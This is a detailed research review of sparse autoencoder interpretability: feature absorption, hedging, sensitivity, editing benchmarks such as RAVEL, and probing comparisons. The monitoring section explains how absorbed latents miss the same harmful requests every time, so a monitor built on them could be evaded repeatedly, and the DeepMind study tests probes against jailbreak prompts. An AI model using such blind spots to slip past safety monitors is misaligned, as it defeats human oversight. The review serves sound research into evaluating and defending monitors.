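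The 95 percent figure comes from a test against random passages, and like all such tests it is weak because random passages seldom include near misses. The figure is also hard to compare with scores for latents, because an agent that can run its own experiments has a large advantage over a model that writes a description from 40 passages. The study uses random-direction baselines when analyzing what neurons compute, and the descriptions need the same control. If agents could describe random combinations of neurons almost as well, the high score would reflect the agents' skill rather than a property of neurons. A fair comparison would have the same agents describe neurons, latents and random directions from one model, and would test all the descriptions on the same passages.

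### Replies to Goodfire

The first reactions to the October essay were divided. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary based on MIT Technology Review's reporting, paraphrases several sceptics. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind Gemma Scope, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Chris Potts of Stanford, who helped to devise the editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings. All three were responding before Goodfire published its measurements.

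Older evidence comes from InceptionV1 itself, whose early layers contain a series of neurons that detect curves at various angles, with some angles missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders found curve detectors that fill gaps in this series and are not apparent from single neurons, and also split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. This is consistent with Cammarata's redesigned network, since a model can have mostly clear neurons and still represent some things in combinations of them. Cammarata leaves open how much combinations matter.

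The most direct test so far concerns sparsity. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9 percent and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
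| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The share of neurons needed falls with model size, from 37.9 to 21.5 percent in Gemma 3, which agrees with Goodfire's view that larger models are cleaner. But the absolute number rises, and a person trying to explain a prediction has to deal with that number. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, whereas Gemma Scope 2's developers recommend dictionaries with 30 to 60 active latents at a layer. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the latents leave a reconstruction error that no fixed budget limits, but they illustrate how an autoencoder leaves fewer units to examine in exchange for that error. Circuits can still be sparse in neurons, as Arora and colleagues found, because a circuit includes only what matters for one output.

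The same replication found that Goodfire's figure depends on which neurons are counted. The Qwen model has a shared expert that processes every token, in addition to the experts chosen by the router, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. When the shared expert is included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under their rule, or 12 percent if all neurons are ranked together. Routing may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because each expert receives only the tokens the router sends it. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made neurons look almost as selective. The model Goodfire studied routes tokens less by their identity, so this explanation may not apply to it.

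Even if Goodfire is right about neurons, this matters little for the best-known latents, because Anthropic and OpenAI trained their autoencoders on the residual stream, which has no neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream instead. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the MLPs do. If she is right, neurons could be the natural units for what a layer computes, but reading the information passed between layers would still require a dictionary of directions.

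## Why does a latent miss cases of the concept it is named for?

A latent can fire only on its concept and still miss many cases of it. The Arabic-script latent, for example, missed cases of the prefix "al-" that another latent picked up. Later work showed that training favors such gaps because they let the autoencoder use fewer active latents. A related problem is that latents mix several concepts when a dictionary has too few latents, or too few active at once. Direct measurements suggest that most latents with good interpretability scores fire on most new examples of the text they respond to, but a minority miss half or more of them.

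### The first-letter test

To find the cases a latent misses, researchers need a concept whose presence they can check on every token. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (*A is for Absorption*, 2024) used the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T", ending with a new word whose first letter the model had to give, and recorded the activation on that word. For each letter, they fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labelled activations. They then searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe.

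No autoencoder's letter latents did as well as the probes. The letter latents had high specificity and low sensitivity in autoencoders with few active latents per token, and low specificity and high sensitivity in those with many.

One latent at layer 3 appears to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score is 0.81, which would mean that it fires on 68 percent of tokens that start with S if it never fired wrongly. For example, it misses "short", even though the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. A different latent, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fires instead.

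Chanin and colleagues checked whether the "short" latent supplies the missing information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Setting it to zero changed the model's answer far more than zeroing any other latent. This effect was no longer significant when they first removed the part of the latent's direction that lies along the probe. They call it absorption when a specific latent represents the general concept in place of the general latent, which does not activate.

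To count such cases, the researchers collected tokens that the probe classified correctly but on which no latent for the letter activated. They checked every latent for the letter because some letters have more than one, such as separate latents for capital and lower-case L. They counted a token as absorbed if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the spelling and its direction partly matched the probe's. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the probe classified correctly.

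Every autoencoder tested showed absorption, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma and others trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in wider dictionaries and at lower L0, and it varied widely between letters. The detection method probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores cases in which the general latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed concept. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because the model has moved information about the letter to the position where it writes the answer.

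Spelling is an unusual concept, but latents for meaning miss cases in the same way. Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on a four-layer language model trained on children's stories. The autoencoder with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In the autoencoder with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

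### Why training rewards the gap

Let a be the direction for "starts with S" and b the direction for the word "short", both of length 1 and at right angles. The activation on "short" is then a + b. For simplicity, let the activation on another S word, such as "snake", be just a. An autoencoder can represent both words in at least two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| S latent: encoder, decoder | a, a | a − b, a |
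| "Short" latent: encoder, decoder | b, b | √2 b, (a + b)/√2 |
| Values on "snake" | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Values on "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and √2 |
| Reconstruction of "short" | a + b | a + b |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| L1 cost on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both versions reconstruct both words perfectly, but the one in which the S latent misses "short" has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. In that version, the S latent's encoder contains −b, which cancels its response to "short".

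Training can also reach absorption gradually. Suppose the S latent's value on "short" falls to 1 − δ, and the "short" latent's direction becomes b + δa to make up the difference. The L1 penalty, with each latent's value multiplied by the length of its direction, is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. An autoencoder that starts with the right latents will therefore drift towards absorption. Chanin and colleagues prove a version of this in which the penalty ignores the length of the directions, so it falls from 2 to 1.

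TopK autoencoders have no L1 penalty, but training still favors absorption because it frees one of the k places for a latent that can reduce the error elsewhere. The team confirmed this with a BatchTopK autoencoder on artificial features. In other artificial tests, an L1 autoencoder recovered four independent features perfectly, but when one feature occurred only together with another, that pair showed absorption. Absorption also occurred when the specific feature came with the general one only 95 percent of the time. The general latent's value then dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both features were present.

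This explains why wider dictionaries have more gaps. A dictionary can absorb "short" only if it has a latent for "short", and wider dictionaries have latents for rarer words. It also means the missed cases can be quite common words, since common words get their own latents first.

The derivation assumes that the model has directions a and b. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) reports that Dorrell (2026) has since explained absorption as a consequence of the L1 objective, without assuming a set of true features.

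*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same word for a different effect, in which latents for apple, banana and pear collapse into a single latent for fruit. Suppose k fruits are present at once, and each differs from the shared fruit direction by a part of size α. With a penalty of λ per active latent, separate latents add λk to the loss, while a single fruit latent adds λ plus an error of α²k. The single latent gives a lower loss when λ exceeds α²k/(k − 1). If only one fruit is present, it never does, so this theory does not explain what happened to "short".

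### Too few latents

Absorption requires room for both a general and a specific latent. When there is room for only one, the autoencoder mixes the two features in that latent. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a single latent on two artificial features. The second feature occurred only alongside the first, in 20 percent of the first's occurrences. The latent should have represented only the first feature, but its direction also contained about a quarter as much of the second as of the first.

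Training to minimize reconstruction error causes this. Suppose the latent has a value of 1 whenever a is present, and b accompanies a 20% of the time. If the latent outputs only a, the squared error is 0 on a and 1 on a + b, for an average of 0.20. If it outputs a + 0.2b, the errors are 0.04 and 0.64, and the average is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. The mixture is slightly wrong every time, but its average error is lower. The team calls this hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here, because the mixed latent fires no more often than the pure one.

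Hedging also occurs between features that are merely correlated. If two features rarely occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. This lowers the latent's activation when both are present, so it could miss its concept in those unusual cases.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B by adding 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continuing training. If an old latent had been hedging, its direction should lose the part that a new latent now covers. They compared the change with what random directions would give, and with the change in a copy of the autoencoder trained for just as long without new latents. They looked only at decoder directions, because absorption changes the general latent's encoder but not its decoder.

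Hedging fell steeply as dictionaries grew from 128 to 65,536 latents, but it never reached zero. In one experiment that added a single latent, the new latent responded to stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent that lost the most to it responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link stylesheets.

Widening a dictionary therefore increases absorption and reduces hedging. The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 are far wider than any in this test, so they should have less hedging. But Sonnet's lacked latents for many rare concepts, so some hedging may remain.

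### Too few active latents

A dictionary with enough latents still mixes features together if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built activations from five artificial features, of which two were present on average. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an L0 of 2, meaning two latents active on average, recovered all five. They then initialized a second autoencoder at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents moved away from that solution and picked up parts of correlated features, with a negative sign where the correlation was negative.

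Many latents could contain negative amounts of other concepts, because most pairs of concepts seldom occur together in text. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter". Such a latent would respond less to a French poem about Harry Potter than to other French poems.

A larger test had 50 features, with 11 present on average. When both were limited to 5 active latents, the trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true features had an error of 4.88. Minimizing reconstruction error therefore leads to the wrong dictionary, and a researcher who compared the two by reconstruction at equal L0 would also choose the wrong one. Setting L0 too low affected all the latents. Setting it too high also produced mixed latents, but many stayed correct. Starting with L0 too low and raising it later only partly corrected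 the latents.

The right L0 for a real model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average similarity between latents' directions, which should rise when latents share parts of the same features. In autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this similarity jumped when L0 fell below about 200. Accuracy at detecting labelled concepts, across more than 100 tasks, peaked at about the same L0. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, including the ones that Gemma Scope 2's developers recommend.

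There is good evidence that a very low L0 does harm, but 200 is not a firm target. On one layer of Gemma, the similarity barely changed over a wide range of L0 values. In the first-letter test, the best single latents came from autoencoders with an L0 of 25 to 100, depending on the layer. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, so one setting may not suit a whole dictionary. The right L0 is also not enough on its own. These main tests used perpendicular artificial features, and in a much more crowded test by Korznikov and colleagues, BatchTopK recovered almost none of the features even with the correct L0.

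### Measured sensitivity

The first-letter test covers one kind of concept, but Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, devised a test for any latent that fires often enough. They collected 15 short passages that activate the latent, including the ten that activate it most strongly, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten similar texts. The latent's sensitivity is the share of these new texts on which it fires. The test doesn't use a description of the latent, so a poor label cannot lower the score.

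One study tested latents from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B, using new texts meant to imitate each latent's activating examples. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (about 6 percent) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Poor imitations do not seem to be the reason. People compared 62 of the failed texts with the latents' real examples, without knowing which kind of text they were judging, and rated 79 percent of them "indistinguishable". Genuine activating passages got that rating 83 percent of the time.

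Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in those of a million, so the share of missed texts roughly doubled. Among dictionaries of the same size, sensitivity was higher when more latents were active. Sensitivity also fell with dictionary size in seven designs of smaller autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. If the decline continues, latents in the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 would miss even more texts, but that is a long way to extrapolate from a model with 2 billion parameters.

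The averages are probably too favourable. Tian and colleagues left out latents that fired too rarely or did not fire on shortened versions of their own examples. These made up 79 percent of the latents they sampled from the million-latent dictionary. The new texts also imitate passages on which the latent already fires. If an S latent never fires on "short", few of the imitations will include that word. A latent can therefore score well and still miss much of the concept that a person would name after reading its examples.

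Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, instead tested whether a latent that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. They trained TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and separately varied the total number of latents and the number active at once. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare latents, defined as those active on 0.5 to 5 percent of sampled activations.

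| Setting varied | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents: 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size: 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Latents active on at least half of the sample were much more stable than rare ones, at 0.956 or above. Rare latents are less stable because a small change in wording can push a latent that barely made the top k below the cutoff. Active latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for those farthest above it.

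The two studies' results appear to conflict on both settings. A likely reason is that they counted different activations. Tian and colleagues started mainly from each latent's strongest examples, while Huang and colleagues counted every active latent, and a higher k admits more weak activations that are easily lost. The newer study also covered a fourfold range of widths, compared with sixteenfold in the older one. On Gemma 2 9B, with 64 active latents, increasing the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 did lower the sensitivity of rare latents slightly, from 0.672 to 0.647.

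A value of 0.5 on the paraphrase test doesn't mean that a latent misses its concept half the time in ordinary use, because the team averaged the activations over each text before applying the autoencoder, which normally processes one token at a time. A paraphrase can also remove what a latent responds to. For example, the latent for the letters "buff" would correctly stop activating if "buffer" became "safety margin".

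### Repairs

Matryoshka autoencoders, whose inner dictionaries must reconstruct the activation on their own, are the best-tested remedy for absorption. Suppose an inner dictionary contains the S latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent does not fire on "short", the inner dictionary reconstructs nothing, and its squared error rises from 1 to 2. With λ = 0.1, not firing reduces the penalties across the two dictionaries by only about 0.16, so absorption no longer lowers the total loss.

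Bussmann and colleagues confirmed this on artificial features arranged in a tree. In an ordinary autoencoder, a general latent stopped firing when a more specific feature was present, but in a Matryoshka autoencoder it kept firing. Matryoshka training also greatly reduced absorption on Gemma 2 2B, as it did in SAEBench. It makes reconstruction slightly worse and takes somewhat longer.

Matryoshka training also brings back hedging, because its inner dictionaries are narrow. In the Gemma experiments of *Feature Hedging*, the innermost dictionary had 128 latents, the smallest width in the hedging test. The paper proposes giving the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss. Hedging adds some of the specific concept to the general latent's encoder and absorption subtracts some, so the right weight can make the two effects cancel. With three equally common specific features, a weight of 0.25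 gave almost perfect latents. When their frequencies were 2, 20 and 50 percent, no single weight worked for all three.

On Gemma, the best results came from giving each dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. With five levels, the smallest has 0.75⁴, or about a third, of the largest one's weight. This version beat both ordinary autoencoders and standard Matryoshka ones on sparse probing and targeted probe perturbation, and still had low absorption. The probing result is more trustworthy, since Chanin's later audit of benchmarks recommended against targeted probe perturbation.

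Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as autoencoders got wider, even with Matryoshka training. Either some absorption remains, or latents also miss cases for other reasons.

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) mentions another proposal, which is to make each latent's encoder vector equal to its decoder direction. This rules out the solution in the table above, where the S latent reads a − b but writes a. Hedging can still occur, because *Feature Hedging* found that a mixed direction still gave the lowest loss for a single latent constrained this way.

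Huang and colleagues tried to fix the cutoff problem by adding a training term. It penalises the autoencoder when a latent that is active on a text does not score clearly higher on the paraphrase than the latents just below the cutoff. On GPT-2, the sensitivity of rare latents rose from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts not used to develop the method, with almost no loss of reconstruction. The gain was much smaller on Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 0.929 to 0.946, and there was no gain on Gemma 2 9B.

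### What a silent latent means for monitoring

Suppose a company screens messages with a latent for harmful requests, and one message in 1,000 is harmful. Suppose too that the latent almost never fires on harmless messages. When it fires, the message is then probably harmful. When it doesn't, the odds that the message is harmful change to

odds after silence = odds before × (1 − sensitivity) / (share of harmless messages on which the latent is silent)

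If 1,000 of every million messages are harmful requests, a message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful before the monitor checks it. With a sensitivity of 0.86, the average for wide Gemma Scope dictionaries, the monitor would miss 140 of those requests, and a message it doesn't flag would still have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of being harmful. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it would miss 500, and the chance would be about 1 in 2,000.

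Absorption makes a latent miss the same kind of case every time. If requests for phishing emails have their own latent, the general one may not fire on any of them, and anyone who discovers this can exploit it repeatedly. Random misses would be less worrying, because a long conversation would give the latent many chances to fire. A latent's interpretability score gives little indication of how often it misses cases, since the score's correlation with sensitivity was only 0.24 in the study by Tian and colleagues.

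The phishing latent still carries the information. A monitor could track a whole group of latents, but its designers would have to know which specific latents had absorbed part of the general concept. *A is for Absorption* found them using a probe trained on labelled examples, and a company with such a probe could use it as the monitor instead of the latents.

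## Can latents isolate a concept chosen in advance?

Most of the tests so far started with a latent and measured what it responds to. Someone who wants to detect harmful requests, or change one fact in a model, starts with a concept and needs to find a latent or small group of latents that represents it. They also need to check that using those latents does not also detect or change related concepts. On open models with up to 9 billion parameters, latents have usually done this less well than methods trained on labelled examples, and in some tests no better than the raw coordinates of the activation.

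### RAVEL

The standard editing test is RAVEL, which Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, built from facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test whether some latents carry "country", researchers proceed as follows:

1. The model reads "Paris is in the country of", and they record the activation on "Paris".
2. The model reads a sentence about another city, such as "Tokyo is a large city", and they record the activation on "Tokyo".
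3. They encode both activations and copy the values of the "country" latents from Tokyo to Paris.
4. They decode the result, put it back into the model, and let the model finish the sentence. It should now answer "Japan".
5. They make the same swap while the model reads "People in Paris speak". It should still answer "French".

The cause score is the share of swaps that change the target fact as intended. The isolation score is the share that leave another fact unchanged. The final score is the average of the two, so an edit that does nothing gets about 50 percent.

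Huang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to swap in Llama 2 7B. One of them, distributed alignment search (DAS), learns new directions in activation space from examples of successful swaps. Most later work used DAS as the supervised comparison.

| What the researchers swap | Trained on swaps? | Score on new entities | Score on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | No | 40.5% | 39.5% |
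| Autoencoder latents | No | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Selected coordinates | Yes | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS directions | Yes | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS directions, also trained to preserve other facts | Yes | 60.1% | 65.6% |

The latents scored no better than an edit that does nothing. But the autoencoder was weak, with 16,384 latents, and was trained on only 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each type of entity. The team also chose the latents with a classifier, which picks those that predict a fact, whether or not swapping them changes the model's answer.

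The Paris example is one of the hardest cases. None of the five supervised methods could separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, although the best one could separate language from continent. These shared failures suggest that Llama 2 itself represents the facts in each pair together. If swapping latents changes both country and language, the autoencoder may therefore be describing the model correctly. A low score counts against the latents only where another method has separated the two facts.

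### Countries and continents in GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, chose two facts that a supervised method can separate, a city's country and its continent. They tried to change the country GPT-2 small gives for a city without changing the continent, and the reverse. They used the 40 cities with single-token names for which the model gave both facts correctly. For each of four public autoencoders, they trained a binary mask that selects which latents to swap, with no limit on the number selected.

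These are the scores for changing the country and keeping the continent:

| What the mask selects from | Layer 1 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94% | 94% |
| Residual-stream coordinates | 71% | 73% |
| OpenAI's autoencoder | 73% | 70% |
| Apollo Research's two autoencoders | 54% and 59% | 44% and 44% |
| Joseph Bloom's autoencoder | 43% | 64% |

Poor reconstruction explains part of the gap. GPT-2 got only 56 percent of the answers right when it ran on the unedited layer 1 reconstruction from Bloom's autoencoder. It got 95 percent right with the reconstruction from OpenAI's, so the OpenAI autoencoder's score of 73 percent must have another cause. Its swaps changed the country 95 percent of the time but preserved the continent only 51 percent. The mask selected about 70 percent of the latents that were active on the cities, so the swaps moved most of what the autoencoder encoded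 about each city.

A score of 73 percent may not reflect any separation. If a mask swaps everything, the country always changes, and the continent answer is still right whenever the two cities are on the same continent. If nearly half the pairs share a continent, the average is roughly 73 percent. The coordinates also scored in the low seventies, and their mask selected 89 percent of them, so their score may come mostly from swapping nearly everything.

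DAS, which provided the upper bound, was trained and tested on the same 40 cities, so it could partly have fitted those cities rather than countries in general. This is also an early result on a very small model, so its two better-known conclusions, that latents did not beat coordinates and that both fell far short of the supervised method, needed checking elsewhere.

### Editing scores on larger models

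SAEBench includes a version of RAVEL for Gemma 2 2B, in which researchers train a mask to choose the latents. On a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 65,000 latents, Chanin measured a cause score of 0.676 and an average score of 0.706, which puts isolation at about 0.74. The average is well above the 0.5 that an edit that does nothing would get, though Korznikov and colleagues got similar scores from a partly random autoencoder. It is also well above the 48.6 percent on Llama 2, but the model, the autoencoder and the method of selecting latents all differ, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from better latents.

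Chanin ran the evaluation five times with different random seeds. The standard deviation was 0.019 for the cause score but only 0.001 for the average of cause and isolation, so isolation must have fallen by almost as much as cause rose. The runs seem to have differed in how aggressive the mask was, but not in the quality of the separation.

Karvonen and colleagues found that RAVEL scores were best when more than 400 latents were active per token, above the usual range of 20 to 200. They suspect that a tighter limit on active latents forces several concepts into one latent. If so, the settings that make an activation easiest to read also make its concepts harder to edit separately.

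In a broader test, latents again did no better than coordinates, and DAS did best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) used models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B and four tasks, including arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. In one task, the model reads that a box is brown and must choose the letter next to "brown". The researchers prepare a second version of each question with the options reordered or the letters changed, and copy part of the activation from one version to the other. If that part carries, say, the position of the right option, the model's answer should change accordingly.

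Other methods may isolate these variables better than DAS does. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entries to *MIB* with nonlinear components substantially improved on earlier ones. Some of these variables may therefore not lie along fixed directions, and if so, no selection of latents would isolate them perfectly. But a successful edit with a nonlinear method does not prove that the model itself stores the variable nonlinearly.

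### Latents as classifiers

Detecting a concept is easier than editing it, because an edit must also leave other things unchanged. Latents are better than residual-stream coordinates for detection. On SAEBench's original five datasets, Karvonen and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.65 for probes on the coordinates, and all their autoencoders did significantly better. On a larger set of 113 tasks, Chanin found that the Gemma Scope dictionary reached 0.763 with one latent per task and 0.800 with five.

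Those 113 tasks come from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested whether latents also beat an ordinary classifier trained on the whole activation. The tasks range from recognising front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another. For each task, the team took Gemma 2 9B's activation on the last token of the text and found the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples. They fitted a logistic regression to those latents and compared it with five standard methods applied to the activation itself, including logistic regression.

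With 113 tasks and many autoencoders, latents will beat the other methods somewhere by luck. The team therefore simulated a practitioner who tries every method, keeps the one that scores best on validation data, and measures it on unseen test data. They compared the practitioner's results with and without latents among the options. When training data were plentiful and balanced, the practitioner chose latents on 14 of the 113 tasks, and including them slightly lowered the average test score.

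The team had expected latents to help most when the data were poor, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful latents should have fewer ways to fit noise.

| Problem with the data | What the researchers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Trained on 2 to 1,024 examples | No meaningful gain from adding latents |
| Imbalanced | Made 5 to 95 percent of the examples positive | No meaningful gain from adding latents |
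| Mislabelled | Flipped up to half of the labels | Latents did worse on average than logistic regression |
| Shifted | Tested on translated or otherwise altered text, in eight tasks | Latents often generalised worse than logistic regression |

In the last two cases, the validation data were unreliable, so the team compared a single latent-based probe directly with logistic regression. The main results also held on Llama 3.1 8B. Some of the same researchers had written an earlier post that was more favourable to latents, and in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* they called the new results "substantially more negative".

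Other positive results depended on what latents were compared with. In 2024, Bricken and co-workers at Anthropic found that latents had a slight advantage in detecting text about biological weapons. They used the highest value that each latent, and each coordinate of the residual stream, reached anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that this method suits latents better, because single coordinates have no special meaning. In their tests, taking the highest value raised the share of tasks on which latents did better from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. The share fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probe could also learn which tokens to attend to.

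In one case a latent had an advantage over logistic regression. The latent, which fires on ungrammatical text, often disagreed with the labels in CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Three language models then judged 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote differed from the dataset's labels on 25 percent. Where the dataset's label appeared to be wrong, the latent agreed with the vote much more often than logistic regression did, because logistic regression had been trained on the faulty labels and the autoencoder had not. Still, logistic regression also flagged sentences with wrong labels, so latents were not needed to discover the problem.

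### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a similar comparison on a practical task, detecting when a user is asking for something harmful. They used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training set combined harmful and harmless requests. The team added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, to some of the harmful requests. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used different datasets, jailbreaks and innocent transformations.

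An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect even on the new jailbreaks, with an AUROC (the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) above 0.999. The best single latent did clearly worse. Groups of about 20 latents fit the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were less accurate on the new jailbreaks. The original autoencoders had not been trained on real chat responses, which might have caused the gap. Further training on conversations closed only about half of it.

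The team also trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's whole reconstruction, which combines all the latents. On prompts like those in training, its AUROC was about 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activation. On the new prompts it was 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower with the chat-trained autoencoder. At an AUROC of about 0.95, a probe ranks one in 20 pairs of positive and negative prompts wrongly, compared with fewer than one in 1,000 for the probe on the original activation. The reconstruction apparently kept enough information to classify familiar prompts but weakened the signal that holds up on unfamiliar ones.

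After this, the team gave lower priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders. They said the harmful-intent result alone would not have been enough, but it followed other negative results on probing, on removing dangerous knowledge and, in a benchmark called AxBench, on steering. They were also concerned about known faults such as absorption and low sensitivity. Most of the clear successes they knew of were in narrow or artificial settings, and they reasoned that a major advance should have produced useful applications more easily. They still expected the method to help with exploring unexplained behaviour, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

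Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to part of this reasoning. He argued that the experiment really tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, and that they might not, even with a perfect autoencoder. He thought a fairer test would have a person read the labels and remove latents that are irrelevant to the task. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a large gap still suggests the autoencoder failed to find the right concepts. Smith and colleagues had themselves said that "harmful intent" might not be a simple combination of concepts in the model.

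Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something close to what Marks proposed. For three tasks on which latents transferred badly, they had a language model rank the top eight latents by relevance, based on their descriptions. On two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant latent improved the score on altered text, by 0.024 and 0.052. These gains were small compared with the latents' earlier drop in score.

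One of these tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". The most relevant latent, described as firing on mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 on the English prompts but only 0.64 on their French translations. It did not fire on the French phrase, and it fired less on all 15 translations the team tried than on the English. Removing irrelevant latents could not help, because the relevant one was narrower than its description. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, responded in every language Anthropic tried. The difference could come from the model or the autoencoder. It could also come from the concept, since a famous bridge has much the same name in many languages.

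### Recognising unanswerable questions

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied a more abstract concept than harmful intent or living rooms, which both have typical vocabulary. They looked for latents in the chat version of Gemma 2 that show whether the model can answer a question from what it knows or has just read. They searched using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, which pairs passages with questions, and then tested the latents they found on four other kinds of question. These included equations with missing values and questions about the ages of people who might or might not be celebrities.

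On SQuAD, the best single latents were right about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 90 percent for a linear probe. Neither method was reliable on other datasets. At the later of two layers, both methods did well on equations, and some latents did well on celebrities, where the probe did badly. The latents did poorly on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Searching for latents with BoolQ instead generally gave worse results.

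BoolQ, equations and celebrities each had good latents, even at the earlier layer, but these were not the ones selected using the SQuAD examples. Combining several of the SQuAD latents improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single latent on the other tasks. Gemma 2 may have no general representation of answerability, only separate ones for missing numbers, unfamiliar people and passages that leave out the answer. The linear probe's failures are consistent with this, so it is unclear whether the latents caused the poor generalization.

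### Word senses, board positions and days of the week

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi et al., 2025) uses words with more than one meaning, for which the right answer is easier to define. The latent most active on "bank" should differ between a sentence about a river and one about a lender, but should be the same in two sentences about lenders. Comparing uses of the same word controls for spelling, which many latents track. Latents in deeper layers separated meanings better, as expected if the model computes a word's meaning from context. Autoencoders with a better trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity did not necessarily separate meanings better.

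Board games provide a complete list of concepts to look for in latents. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders on small transformers that had learned chess and Othello from game transcripts. For each fact about the board, such as a knight on a certain square, they looked for the single latent that matched it best. They also tried to reconstruct the board from all the latents that were almost always right when they fired. A latent that fires for that knight only in certain openings does badly on the first measure but still contributes to the second. Linear probes did better than latents on both measures.

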